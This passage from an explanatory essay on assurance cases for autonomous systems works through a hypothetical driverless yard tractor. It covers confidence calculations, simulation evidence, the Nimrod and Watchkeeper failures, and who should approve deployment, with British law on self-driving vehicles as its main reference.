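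θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

θ is the prior confidence, ε is the rate it concerns and p is the target. The table shows how long the fifty tractors must run without an injury before this confidence reaches 95 per cent.

| Prior confidence in one injury per million hours or fewer | Hours without an injury | Time for fifty tractors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 | 16 months |
| 75% | 205,000 | 10 months |
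| 90% | 83,000 | 4 months |

The method saves no time when prior evidence is weak. Its 95 per cent is a probability that the claim is true, which is not quite what 95 per cent means in the rule of three. The prior belief has to concern a rate better than the target, because if ε equals p, the exponentials cancel and confidence stays at θ however long the tractors run.

The mathematics protects against an overoptimistic curve, but the result will still be too high if the reviewer starts with too much confidence. If the evidence justified only 50 per cent confidence beforehand, 83,000 hours would bring it to 68 per cent, not 95. The initial 90 per cent would most likely come from a confidence assessment of the kind that Graydon and Holloway distrusted. Reviewers must also settle this figure before they see the test results, or they will count the same evidence twice.

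If an injury occurs during the test, the guaranteed confidence can fall to zero, because the least favourable curve may put the reviewers' 90 per cent at a rate of zero, which a single injury rules out. Analysts can prevent this by also stating a limit below which nobody believes the tractor's injury rate could fall, but that limit needs evidence too.

### Simulation and chosen scenarios

Most hours in the yard are uneventful, so developers can learn faster by testing the dangerous moments. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a trailer once every 1,000 hours. If the developer simulates this 30,000 times and the tractor never hits the worker, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one collision per 10,000 such events, or one per 10 million hours. Showing this by ordinary driving would take 30 million hours without such a collision.

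This saving depends on the simulator. If the developer stages the event 300 times in the yard with a dummy and never hits it, those real trials support a limit of one collision per 100 events, or one per 100,000 hours, which would use up the whole target. The limit from simulation is a hundred times lower, but it relies on the claim that the simulated tractor behaves like the real one, and the case has to support that claim with its own evidence.

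Before using simulation results as evidence, the developer should show that the simulation runs the same software as the tractor and that its camera images contain the glare, rain and dirt that affect the real detector. Matching a few successful runs is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic. A better check is whether the simulated tractor also fails in situations where the real one failed. Simulated workers have to move as real ones do around a driverless tractor. The developer also needs records of how often each scenario occurs. If workers step out every 100 hours instead of every 1,000, the risk from that scenario is ten times as high.

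The choice of scenarios also limits what simulation can show. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In its simulations, Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes people make, but crashes between human drivers cannot include those that only a machine would cause. In 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian and probably worsened their injuries. A simulation that stopped at the moment of impact would not have included the dragging.

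Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing test driving with simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes. They expect some uncertainty to remain even then, so they want regulators to plan from the start to revise their rules as evidence comes in.

### New software and new streets

All these calculations assume that the system tested is the one that will go into use. Between monthly retrainings, the fifty tractors run for about 20,800 hours in total. If nobody is hurt in that time, the rule of three supports a claim of no more than one injury per 7,000 hours for that version of the detector, which is fourteen times the target rate. Even in the most favourable row of the Bayesian table, supporting the target takes four months of operation, so a detector that changes every month would never run long enough.

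The developer can reuse some of the earlier evidence. Running the new detector on recordings of past approaches would show whether it misses anyone the old one found. The earlier hours still count for parts that did not change, such as the brakes and the laser scanner. Retraining only three times a year would also help, though known faults would remain for longer.

Waymo combines all its software releases in one crash record because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions about any one of them. The combined record is a sound measure of how the service has performed so far. It cannot rule out that the latest release is worse than earlier ones, because a fault introduced last week would barely change an average over 271 million miles.

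Moving a system to a new place weakens the evidence in a similar way. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of American workshops, warns that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco.

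In Austin the rate was 3 per cent above the human one, based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The early figure was therefore no reason to think the cars were dangerous in Austin, and the good record in Phoenix was only partial evidence that they would be safe there. None of the five areas has much snow, so the record is very little evidence of how the cars would perform in a northern winter.

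### Cases that change during operation

Engineers need a way to detect when the evidence in an assurance case has gone out of date. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers keep collecting data after a system enters service and use them to revise their confidence in particular claims. UL 4600 offers a practical way to do this through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a claim in the case. If a measurement breaches its threshold, the claim is false.

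Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries, while leading indicators give earlier warning. For example, the tractor's developer might claim that the camera will miss a person and leave the laser scanner to stop the tractor in no more than one approach in 1,000. The fifty tractors make about 2,100 approaches a month, so two such stops a month would be tolerable and ten would need an explanation. At the human drivers' rate, there would be about 1.25 injuries a year, and a fivefold increase could take many months to become obvious. But the developer also has to show that the stops are related to injuries, because a camera and a scanner that both missed the worker behind the plywood would produce no stop.

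If an assurance case doesn't quantify confidence in its claims, a breach can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes using subjective logic to express confidence in each claim and revising that confidence by degrees as the system runs.

Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Before any allowance for doubts about the test data, this gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. During operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time and records a breach whenever the detector misses at least half the nearby cones in a frame. If two of the ten frames were breaches, simply adding them to the test counts would lower the belief from 0.956 to 0.955.

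Herd and Heinemann consider this response too small for a safety warning, so after adding the counts they also move some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of a breach. If two frames in ten show a breach, that evidence is 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17, and a simple proportional transfer would reduce the belief to about 0.80. Runs without a breach then restore it slowly. In simulated drives, belief fell after breaches and rose when there were none, but much of the uncertainty remained after a short night-time drive.

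The result works better as an alarm than as an estimate of risk. The method departs from Bayes' rule by design, so a belief of 0.80 does not mean the claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true. It also treats each group of ten frames as independent of the last, although consecutive groups usually show the same cones in the same light. An hour on one empty stretch of road could therefore raise confidence a lot while adding very little information. The paper suggests that fleet managers act only when a drop in confidence lasts for some minimum period, and that regulators may prefer regular summaries to a live feed.

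The simulator also had the position of every cone. A tractor in the yard has no such record of the people around it, so its monitor cannot count the people that every sensor missed. The developer would have to pay people to watch samples of the recordings or install separate cameras in the yard, and would need evidence that those cameras can detect people in the dark and the rain.

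## Have assurance cases caught the faults they should?

Real assurance cases are harder to judge than the one for the imaginary yard tractor, because most are confidential and the public usually learns what one contained only after an accident. Two of the best-documented failures concern British military aircraft, the Nimrod and the Watchkeeper drone.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry, said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had caught fire on an exposed hot pipe. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during the refuelling, and design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 contributed.

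The aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of Haddon-Cave's report quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a case drawn up with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

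The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the last of the three design flaws dated from 1989, and the aircraft had flown with all three for only about twelve years when work on the case began. The assumption also affected the work itself, as engineers assembled documents for a conclusion they already believed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the case as a documentary exercise rather than an analytical one.

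The hot pipe was on the list of hazards. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", this one among them, while giving the impression that it had finished. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading them. The team later graded the fire risk as tolerable. Under the rule that Bloomfield and Rushby use for defeaters, each open hazard would have left the top claim unsupported, but such a rule works only if someone reads the reports.

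Haddon-Cave named ten people at the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and blamed the ministry for sacrificing safety to cut costs, according to *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, a news report archived by News Sniffer. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate its flying. In 2015 it formed the Defence Safety Authority, which Army Technology's *Safety in defence conference* traces to the Nimrod accident.

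### Watchkeeper

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone. A crew on the ground tells it where to go, and an onboard computer flies it. In February 2014 it received a release to service, which Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper achieves UK MoD Release to Service* describes as a formal statement that an acceptable safety case exists. Five of the drones crashed between October 2014 and June 2018. The third had flown less than 33 hours of a planned life of 6,000 hours. Army Technology now puts the losses at eight or more from a fleet of 54.

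That one crashed into Cardigan Bay on 3 February 2017, during a trial in icing conditions. Both of its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, became blocked after a long time in cloud and rain. The flight software reacted to false airspeeds by pitching the drone up and down until it stalled. The drone had stayed within every weather limit on its permit, so the Defence Safety Authority (2019) inferred that the designers had overestimated its ability to fly in cloud. The software could reject readings from one faulty sensor, but the same weather had disabled both. The design organisation's British engineers did not fully understand the logic that chose which readings to reject. Data from two earlier flights with airspeed warnings could have revealed the problem, but nobody had fully analysed them.

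Another Watchkeeper crashed into the same bay on 24 March. Its flight computer had two halves, A and B, so that B could take over if A failed. A failed, probably because of a faulty fuse or capacitor, and a monitor handed control to B. But B was in standby and could not fly the aircraft. It had no working data link to the ground before take-off, so it never received the command to leave standby. The monitor could detect that B was running, but not which mode it was in.

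Two fault codes, 644 and 649, appeared together in pre-flight checks whenever B had no link. Engineers had been reporting them since 2013, and a procedure for dealing with them had existed since August of that year. The maintenance staff didn't use it, and instructors told crews that flying with both codes was acceptable. This drone had flown with both codes at least 11 times in the six weeks before the crash. A performance indicator attached to the claim that B was ready to take over would have shown that the claim was false on each of those flights.

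The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) connects this failure to the way engineers had built the safety case. They relied on the integrity level of each unit, a grade for how dependably it performs its safety function, and the investigators found little evidence that the engineers understood how the units interacted. A case for the tractor could have the same gap if it showed that the laser scanner and the brakes are each dependable but did not address whether the scanner can be switched on but disconnected from the brakes.

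The weakness in the safety case did not bring the drone down, though, and the investigators recorded it as an observation, separate from the causes and contributory factors. They put more weight on the missing technical information, the unused procedure and the poor training.

Assessors had already noticed that part of the evidence was missing. In September 2013 the Military Aviation Authority gave Watchkeeper's design "Limited Assurance", the second lowest of four grades. Its first recommendation concerned several components that had not been rigorously and independently evaluated, including the flight computer's monitor. That recommendation was still open when Watchkeeper entered service five months later. In September 2016 the project team expected to complete the evaluation by November. Four months after that date, the monitor switched control to a computer that could not fly the aircraft.

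The connection suggests that an independent evaluation might have prevented the crash, but doesn't prove it, because the evaluators could also have missed the fault. The drone was a newer version flying under a test permit, but the problem with the codes also affected the version in service. The investigators concluded that the certification process was not a factor in the February crash.

In July 2019, a remote pilot lost control of a 95 kg unmanned aircraft, the Alauda Airspeeder, during a demonstration in Sussex, and the "kill switch" had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace used by flights arriving at Gatwick, and crashed about 40 metres from occupied houses. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reported in its *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document* that the aircraft's makers had not designed, built or tested it to any recognisable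 standard. It also criticised several statements in the operator's safety case.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method invites such failures by encouraging confirmation bias. Safety engineers traditionally take the opposite approach, hazard analysis, and look for ways the system could cause harm. Leveson wanted people writing assurance cases to do the same and try to show that the system is unsafe.

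The Nimrod fits this criticism closely, since its engineers began with the conclusion. Watchkeeper fits it less well. Its engineers may have wanted to believe that the design was safe, but the investigators kept finding that people did not understand how the system worked. An engineer who doesn't know that half of a computer can be stuck in standby will miss the hazard even when trying to show that the system is unsafe.

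Defenders of assurance cases have largely accepted that the bias exists and tried to design the process to counter it. One remedy is to require a search for doubts, as eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 do. This requirement directly addresses Leveson's point, but the developer usually writes the doubts as well as the case, and can choose easy ones. Haddon-Cave also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

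Starting early would also help. BAE Systems began work on the Nimrod's case after the aircraft had been flying for three decades. Watchkeeper's certifiers had to match existing design and test reports to requirements set afterwards. Any fault found that late is expensive to correct. If the tractor's developer notices at the drawing stage that the trailer can cut a corner and hit someone, adding a side sensor costs little. Once fifty tractors are at work, the developer has a strong reason to argue that the hazard is remote.

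Independent review is the third common answer, and its record is less encouraging. The Nimrod's independent adviser supported the sign-off without reading the reports. Watchkeeper's assessors read the evidence and reported the gap in writing, but the drone entered service anyway. Review only works if the reviewer examines the case properly and someone acts on the findings.

Defenders can also say that these were bad safety cases, and that bad examples do not discredit a method. Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a proper case would have saved the aircraft supports them. Other methods fail too, as they did when American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX without a safety case of this kind. But if every failure is blamed on bad work, no accident could ever count against the method, so any judgement of it has to include how often ordinary teams do it well.

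### What practitioners say they do

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. They had an average of 16 years' experience in system assurance. Nine had worked on cases for road vehicles and six on cases for defence, and 13 were in North America.

All 19 participants had used review by peers or independent reviewers, though one thought people relied too much on peer review. Only five described checking step by step whether each set of subclaims supports the claim above it. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists, often based on a standard such as UL 4600.

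The best evidence in the interviews that searching for doubts works comes from one participant, whose organisation had written a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first looked for reasons to doubt a case, it found "something like 25 problems" that its members had not seen before. They could fix some immediately, but about 12 were difficult. This supports Leveson, because writing the earlier cases had not revealed the problems, and also her critics, because looking for doubts did. However, the account is one person's recollection, and the participant did not say how serious the problems were. A fresh team using an ordinary hazard analysis might also have found many of them.

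Only two participants had used a numerical confidence method on a real system; one was positive about such methods and the other's view was unclear. Thirteen participants viewed the methods unfavourably. They doubted the results were trustworthy, as Graydon and Holloway did, and one worried about having to defend a figure of 86 per cent to a regulator. But at least 12 of these 13 critics had never used one on a real system, and one had not heard of the methods before the interview. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why people avoid the methods than of how the methods perform.

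Seventeen participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, although three also described projects that it had harmed. Fourteen had used the results to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system. Only six had used them to support a decision to put a system into use, the purpose that matters most to an approver. Extra work was the most common obstacle, mentioned by 13, and seven mentioned poor safety culture. An organisation that sees safety work as a hindrance has little reason to assess confidence if doing so may create more of that work.

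Diemert and colleagues recruited a convenience sample through their own professional networks, so the 12 out of 19 participants who used defeaters do not show that 63 per cent of all practitioners use them. The researchers could not have drawn a random sample, because no list of practitioners exists. They tried to include people from many industries, but only people who had worked on assurance cases could take part. This excluded engineers who had rejected the method or never needed it, so the sample probably leans towards people who find assurance cases useful. The interviews were also open-ended, so participants may have used methods they forgot to mention.

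### Do assurance cases reduce accidents?

Neither the participants' opinions nor most of the earlier research can show whether assurance cases have caught the faults they should. Diemert and colleagues compare their results with five studies published between 2008 and 2022, which used interviews or questionnaires to collect answers from 133 people in total. Respondents generally valued assurance cases for organising and communicating information, but worried about the work involved. None of the five studies compared accident rates with and without assurance cases.

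NASA commissioned a broader study, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), for which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven benefits that people claim for assurance cases and set out the evidence for and against each. The review is a useful summary of the debate, but it can be no stronger than the studies it draws on, and it did not include a controlled comparison of accidents.

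There is almost no direct evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents more than other methods do. Offshore accidents fell after safety cases became compulsory, and airliner software has a good record without them, but neither record shows what would have happened under the other approach. Accident inquiries cannot settle the question either. When a case leads engineers to move a hot pipe before it causes a fire, there is no accident to investigate, so the public record contains many more of the method's failures than its successes.

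A direct test would need an impractical number of accidents. Suppose safety cases really cut accidents by 20 per cent, and an analyst compares two equally large groups of similar systems, one with cases and one without. With the same error limits as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for cars, the number of accidents needed in the group without cases is:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 + 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8)² ≈ 278

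The other group would have about 223 accidents, making roughly 500 in all. An analyst might find that many minor injuries in ports, but not that many reactor or airliner accidents. They would also have to rule out other differences between the groups, since companies that choose to write careful cases may be more careful in general.

Researchers could more easily test whether the method finds faults. Diemert and colleagues call for controlled experiments on ways of assessing confidence, and similar experiments could compare whole methods. Experimenters might plant 20 faults in the design of a driverless tractor, then ask some teams to write an assurance case and others to do a conventional hazard analysis in the same time. If the true detection rates were 60 and 50 per cent, about 16 teams per method would be enough to reveal the difference, assuming that a team that found one fault was no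 more likely to find another. In practice good teams would find more faults of every kind, so the experiment would need more teams. It would also test only for faults that the experimenters had thought of, and they might not think of a design with two halves of a computer in different modes.

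## Why does a case need someone's approval?

Someone with authority decided that the army could use Watchkeeper while a recommendation about its flight computer was still open. A better safety case might have changed that decision, but someone would still have had to make it. The five main arguments for requiring such a decision do not all support the same kind of approver.

### Some doubt always remains

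The evidence in a case never guarantees the top claim. The tractor's reviewers had 0.77 confidence that its three subclaims all hold, and they had a residual doubt about visitors in dark clothes on wet nights. Someone has to judge whether that is good enough, because no calculation can settle it. The port could approve any machine whose case scores at least 0.95, but someone would have to choose that threshold and answer for relying on scores that nobody has compared with accident records. Refusing the tractor is also a decision under doubt, because human drivers will keep injuring people in the meantime.

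This argument is hard to dispute, but it shows only that somebody must decide. The developer's chief engineer could do it.

### "Acceptably safe" is a value judgement

Measurement might show that fifty tractors will injure 1.25 people a year, but it can't show whether that is acceptable. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission start their 2022 report on self-driving vehicles from the standard definition that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. People tolerate a risk more readily when it is familiar, voluntary or useful to them. The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), prepared by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, found no empirically verifiable answer to how safe is safe enough. It suggested that if people come to see self-driving cars as they see trains and aircraft, they could expect them to be a hundred times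 safer than human-driven cars.

Lawmakers can settle much of a value judgement in advance by choosing a test, so it doesn't have to be made from scratch for every machine. British law has two tests that suit the tractor and the self-driving car.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Under this test, known as ALARP, the owner weighs a risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. The owner can leave out a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion" between the two. The wording comes from the judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal case about a mine, which is quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*.

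Suppose side scanners would prevent one in five of the injuries the tractors cause. Over ten years the fifty tractors would injure about 12.5 people, so the scanners would prevent about 2.5 injuries. If the port values each injury avoided at £100,000, the benefit is £250,000. Scanners at £8,000 each would cost £400,000. They would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a cost of 1.6 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the port should fit them. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the port would also subtract its own savings from the cost. If the scanners prevented £100,000 of damage to trailers, the ratio would fall to 1.2. At £80,000 each, the scanners would cost 16 times the benefit before any savings, and the port could probably refuse to fit them.

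The judges did not say where between 1.2 and 16 the disproportion becomes gross, and HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance since. *Legislation and proportionality*, in the safety magazine SHP, points out that the case was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act that HSE enforces. HSE's staff therefore have to judge whether an owner's measures are acceptable. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* directs them to good practice as a guide, but there may be little established practice for a driverless tractor.

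HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which applies to sites with major chemical hazards, divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. ALARP matters most in the middle band. The usual guideline for that band's upper limit is a one in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and one in 10,000 for the public. These limits already contain a value judgement, since they allow an employer to expose its workers to ten times the risk it may impose on the public.

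### As safe as a competent and careful driver

The other test compares the machine with a human driver. A competent and careful driver sets a higher standard than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified. In the commissions' consultation, 22 of 89 respondents chose the careful driver and 24 the average one, and most of the rest proposed variations or something else.

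Parliament set the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and in June 2026 ministers proposed to set the standard at that minimum. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same one, and that a stricter rule would probably delay the introduction of cars that might save lives. Ministers also rejected a numerical target, because early fleets will drive too few miles to show whether they meet it. They drafted ten principles instead, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

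Before a car goes into use, examiners can test its behaviour but not its crash rate. But the government assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. The insurer AXA UK had warned the commissions that people and machines have different weaknesses. A car could drive perfectly throughout its test and still fail to recognise a person carrying a sheet of plywood.

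The two tests can also give different results. If the tractor were as safe as a careful driver, it would pass the comparison, but it would still fail ALARP if a £200 sensor would halve the remaining injuries.

### Why the Law Commissions wanted ministers to set the standard

Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. Some would have allowed the vehicles once they were 5 to 10 per cent safer, because this would save lives at once and the technology would keep improving. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75 per cent fewer casualties.

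More crash data would not settle this, because the two sides give weight to different things. Supporters of a low standard count every life equally and accept whatever crashes remain. But some of those crashes could resemble ones caused by drunk drivers, which society does not accept now. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. With no driver to punish, the same kind of crash would become a normal part of the system. Total deaths could also fall while deaths among cyclists or disabled people rose.

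*Automated Vehicles* (2022), the summary of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's report, concludes that how safe is safe enough is "essentially a political question". The commissions recommended that ministers publish a measurable standard and that expert regulators apply it to particular vehicles. They had earlier proposed that a minister decide, on a regulator's advice, whether a vehicle was safe enough. Of 82 respondents, 59 agreed with that proposal, according to the analysis published by the Scottish Law Commission. Opponents said that a minister would lack expertise or might be swayed by things other than safety, and two organisations cited decisions about smart motorways as a warning.

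Limiting ministers to the general standard answers part of that objection, but the regulator would still have to make some value judgements, such as whether to accept a car that cannot cope with an aircraft landing on a motorway. The reasoning also supports public accountability more strongly than it supports choosing a minister. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested a board that might include the minister, and such a board could also be accountable.

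It may be impossible in practice to check whether vehicles meet a safety standard that ministers choose. If ministers required 5 per cent fewer deaths, a fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles to show that it complied, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The commissions accepted that the standard would mainly be useful after vehicles were on the road, when regulators could compare the vehicles' record with human drivers'.

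### The author has an interest in a yes

The developer earns nothing from a tractor that stays in the workshop, so it has a financial incentive to conclude that the tractor is safe, and confirmation bias can affect even an honest engineer. An independent assessor helps, but others can go ahead despite the assessor's findings, as happened with Watchkeeper. These are reasons for having an approver who is independent of the case's author and has the power to refuse.

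Approvers have interests too. The government that will authorise self-driving cars also hopes for a British market worth £41.7 billion by 2035. Christian Wolmar, a transport journalist and long-standing sceptic about driverless cars, complains about ministers' enthusiasm for them in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026). An approver may also lean against approval, because the public will blame it for a crash it allowed but rarely for injuries that earlier approval would have prevented. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, proposed requiring ministers to publish their reasons when they depart from the regulator's advice. This would make a minister's interest easier to notice, though it would not remove it.

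### Some people never agreed to the risk

The port's staff can question the use of the tractor through their managers or union, but a visiting lorry driver cannot, and nobody can ask every pedestrian in a city to consent to a driverless taxi. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) suggests that where people cannot give informed consent, trusted and trustworthy regulators may give it for them.

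They also propose an ethics assurance case, which argues that using a system would be ethically acceptable. The decision to deploy the system passes their test if every affected group "could not reasonably reject" it. People can object to anything, so an objection defeats the claim only if it is reasonable given other people's interests.

For each group, the developer first lists the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's control over their own lives. The lists for the yard might look like this.

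| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port company | Lower costs | Claims for damages | None |
| Yard staff | A share of the savings in their pay | Being hit | Constant filming |
| Tractor drivers | None | Losing their jobs | Little say in the change |
| Visiting lorry drivers | None | Being hit | Must wear the port's raincoats |

No group may bear only risk, and a group that gains very little must receive compensation. The tractor fails this test for both its former drivers and the lorry drivers. The port might retrain the tractor's former drivers and give the lorry drivers a faster turnaround and a waiting room out of the tractor's reach. The developer then checks that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and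 practical facts until everyone can endorse the distribution. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the strongest parties from dominating.

The extra work serves a purpose, because an ordinary safety case could rate the tractor acceptable without mentioning that lorry drivers gain nothing from it. But Porter and colleagues worked through only one example, an imaginary taxi service, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure harms such as anxiety or loss of privacy. The method also still needs an approver, who should not be the developer, to decide whether the lorry drivers' objection is reasonable.

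A regulator's consent stands in for the consent of the people exposed to the risk, and it becomes less convincing as the regulator becomes more remote from them. According to Wolmar, central government rather than Transport for London is setting the timetable for driverless cars in the capital. He welcomes the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) for seeking more local accountability. Its criteria for consenting to such services include congestion, accessibility and the work of the emergency services as well as road danger.

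### Someone must answer for the decision

Under the commissions' scheme, authorisation marks the point at which responsibility for how a car drives itself moves from the person in the driving seat to the company that put the car forward. A human driver who runs someone over may have to explain it in court, whereas the company answers to a regulator. An insurer compensates victims, who do not have to prove fault.

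Parliament could have named a responsible company without requiring anyone to examine its safety case. Approval adds a record of who accepted which doubts, and on what evidence, so an inquiry can later ask whether the decision was reasonable. But more signatures do not necessarily mean more accountability, as the sign-off of the Nimrod safety case showed.

### The case against approval

Delay is the most serious objection to requiring approval, because a safer machine can't prevent injuries until someone approves it. Five AI, a British developer, told the commissions that if the initial standard were too high, it would be hard to meet and hard to prove it had been met, and might leave the market to a few companies.

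The cost of waiting depends on how likely the case is to be right. Suppose the fifty tractors would halve injuries from 1.25 to 0.625 a year if their case is right, but raise them to 12.5 if it is wrong. If P is the probability that it is right, using them for a year breaks even with keeping the human drivers when:

P × 0.625 + (1 − P) × 12.5 = 1.25, so P ≈ 0.95

If the probability is below 0.95, waiting for better evidence is the safer choice. But if the port would detect and withdraw a bad fleet after three months, the 12.5 falls to about 4.1 and the break-even probability drops to 0.82. Provisional approval, with close monitoring and a real power to withdraw, therefore answers much of this objection for the tractor. It would not help with a machine whose first failure could kill hundreds of people.

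Approval can also become a formality. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British motor industry's trade body, argued that the minister's decision should be a "mere formality" after an objective technical process. That would be harmless if the process settled every question, but someone would still have to make the value judgements. The greater danger is that someone approves a case nobody has examined. Thatcham Research, Aviva and the National Physical Laboratory wanted a regulator's refusal to bind the minister, so that at least a failed examination would block approval.

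Some critics fear that approval moves responsibility from the maker to the state. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation warned that people may take authorisation as official endorsement of how a car handles personal data, and they could easily make the same assumption about safety. The law can keep that responsibility with the maker. Under ALARP, the owner still does the calculation, and the UK government's draft principles make the regulated company responsible for complying with them. It is harder to stop a developer from designing a car to pass the examination rather than to be safe.

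Liability might work better than approval. A company that pays for every injury has a reason to look for faults that no regulator would find, and it knows its product best. Liability works well where injuries are fairly common, easy to trace and within the company's means to pay for, as they might be in the yard, but badly where one accident could bankrupt the company. Nor does any payment make up for a death. The commissions combined liability with approval. Insurers compensate victims, and the authority checks a company's financial standing before authorising its car.

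Self-certification is quicker than approval and suits stable products with detailed standards, such as a tractor's brakes. It is a poor fit for the tractor's person detector, because no standard sets how many people the detector may miss, and the maker would be certifying it against its own threshold.

### Approval is not supervision

Approval is different from supervision, though a developer might argue that a weaker case will do because a person will watch the machine at work. An approver decides whether people may use the system, while a supervisor tries to catch its mistakes during use.

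People are poor at this kind of monitoring. The commissions cite research showing that passive monitoring is harder than doing the task. They also cite a warning from the safety researchers Koopman and Osyk about systems that fail often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep a supervisor alert. The commissions would therefore authorise a car as self-driving only if it is safe with nobody monitoring it. The car could ask the person in the driving seat to take over, but only with a clear signal and enough time. Some reviews suggest ten seconds, but the evidence is unsettled, so the company would have to justify its figure and disclose how likely people are to miss the signal.

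The same problem arises in the yard. With a heavy load on wet ground, the tractor needs about 13 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second. If it relied on a remote supervisor who took two seconds to react, it would need about 21 metres. Supervision is one more safety measure, so the case has to support it with evidence, and the approver has to judge whether it is enough.

### Approval inside and outside the organisation

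The commissions left ports out of their scheme because the Health and Safety at Work Act and occupiers' liability seemed to them to be enough where the public has no access. The port's managers could therefore approve the tractor themselves, whereas a car with the same software would need a public authority's permission to drive itself on a road.

Internal approvers know the system and can act within days. They also share its budget and deadlines, as the Ministry of Defence's team did with the Nimrod. A port could reduce the conflict by giving the decision to a safety director who reports to the board rather than to the manager who bought the tractors. A regulator is further from those pressures and can compare many companies, but it is slower and usually knows less about each product. Unlike a safety director, it also has a public mandate to decide which risks a company may impose on strangers.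 The argument from consent therefore supports external approval more strongly on a public street than in a closed yard, where the main strangers are visiting lorry drivers.

Many systems need both kinds of approval, especially if they keep changing. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation proposed that a company should send the regulator a revised safety case report when a change extends what a car can do or might shift risk from one class of road user to another, but not when the change only adjusts the car's path planning to save energy. On that principle, an internal approver could approve a monthly retraining that left the detector's errors largely unchanged. A version that made fewer unnecessary stops but missed more crouching people would have to go back to the regulator.

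## Who approves autonomous systems today, and on what terms?

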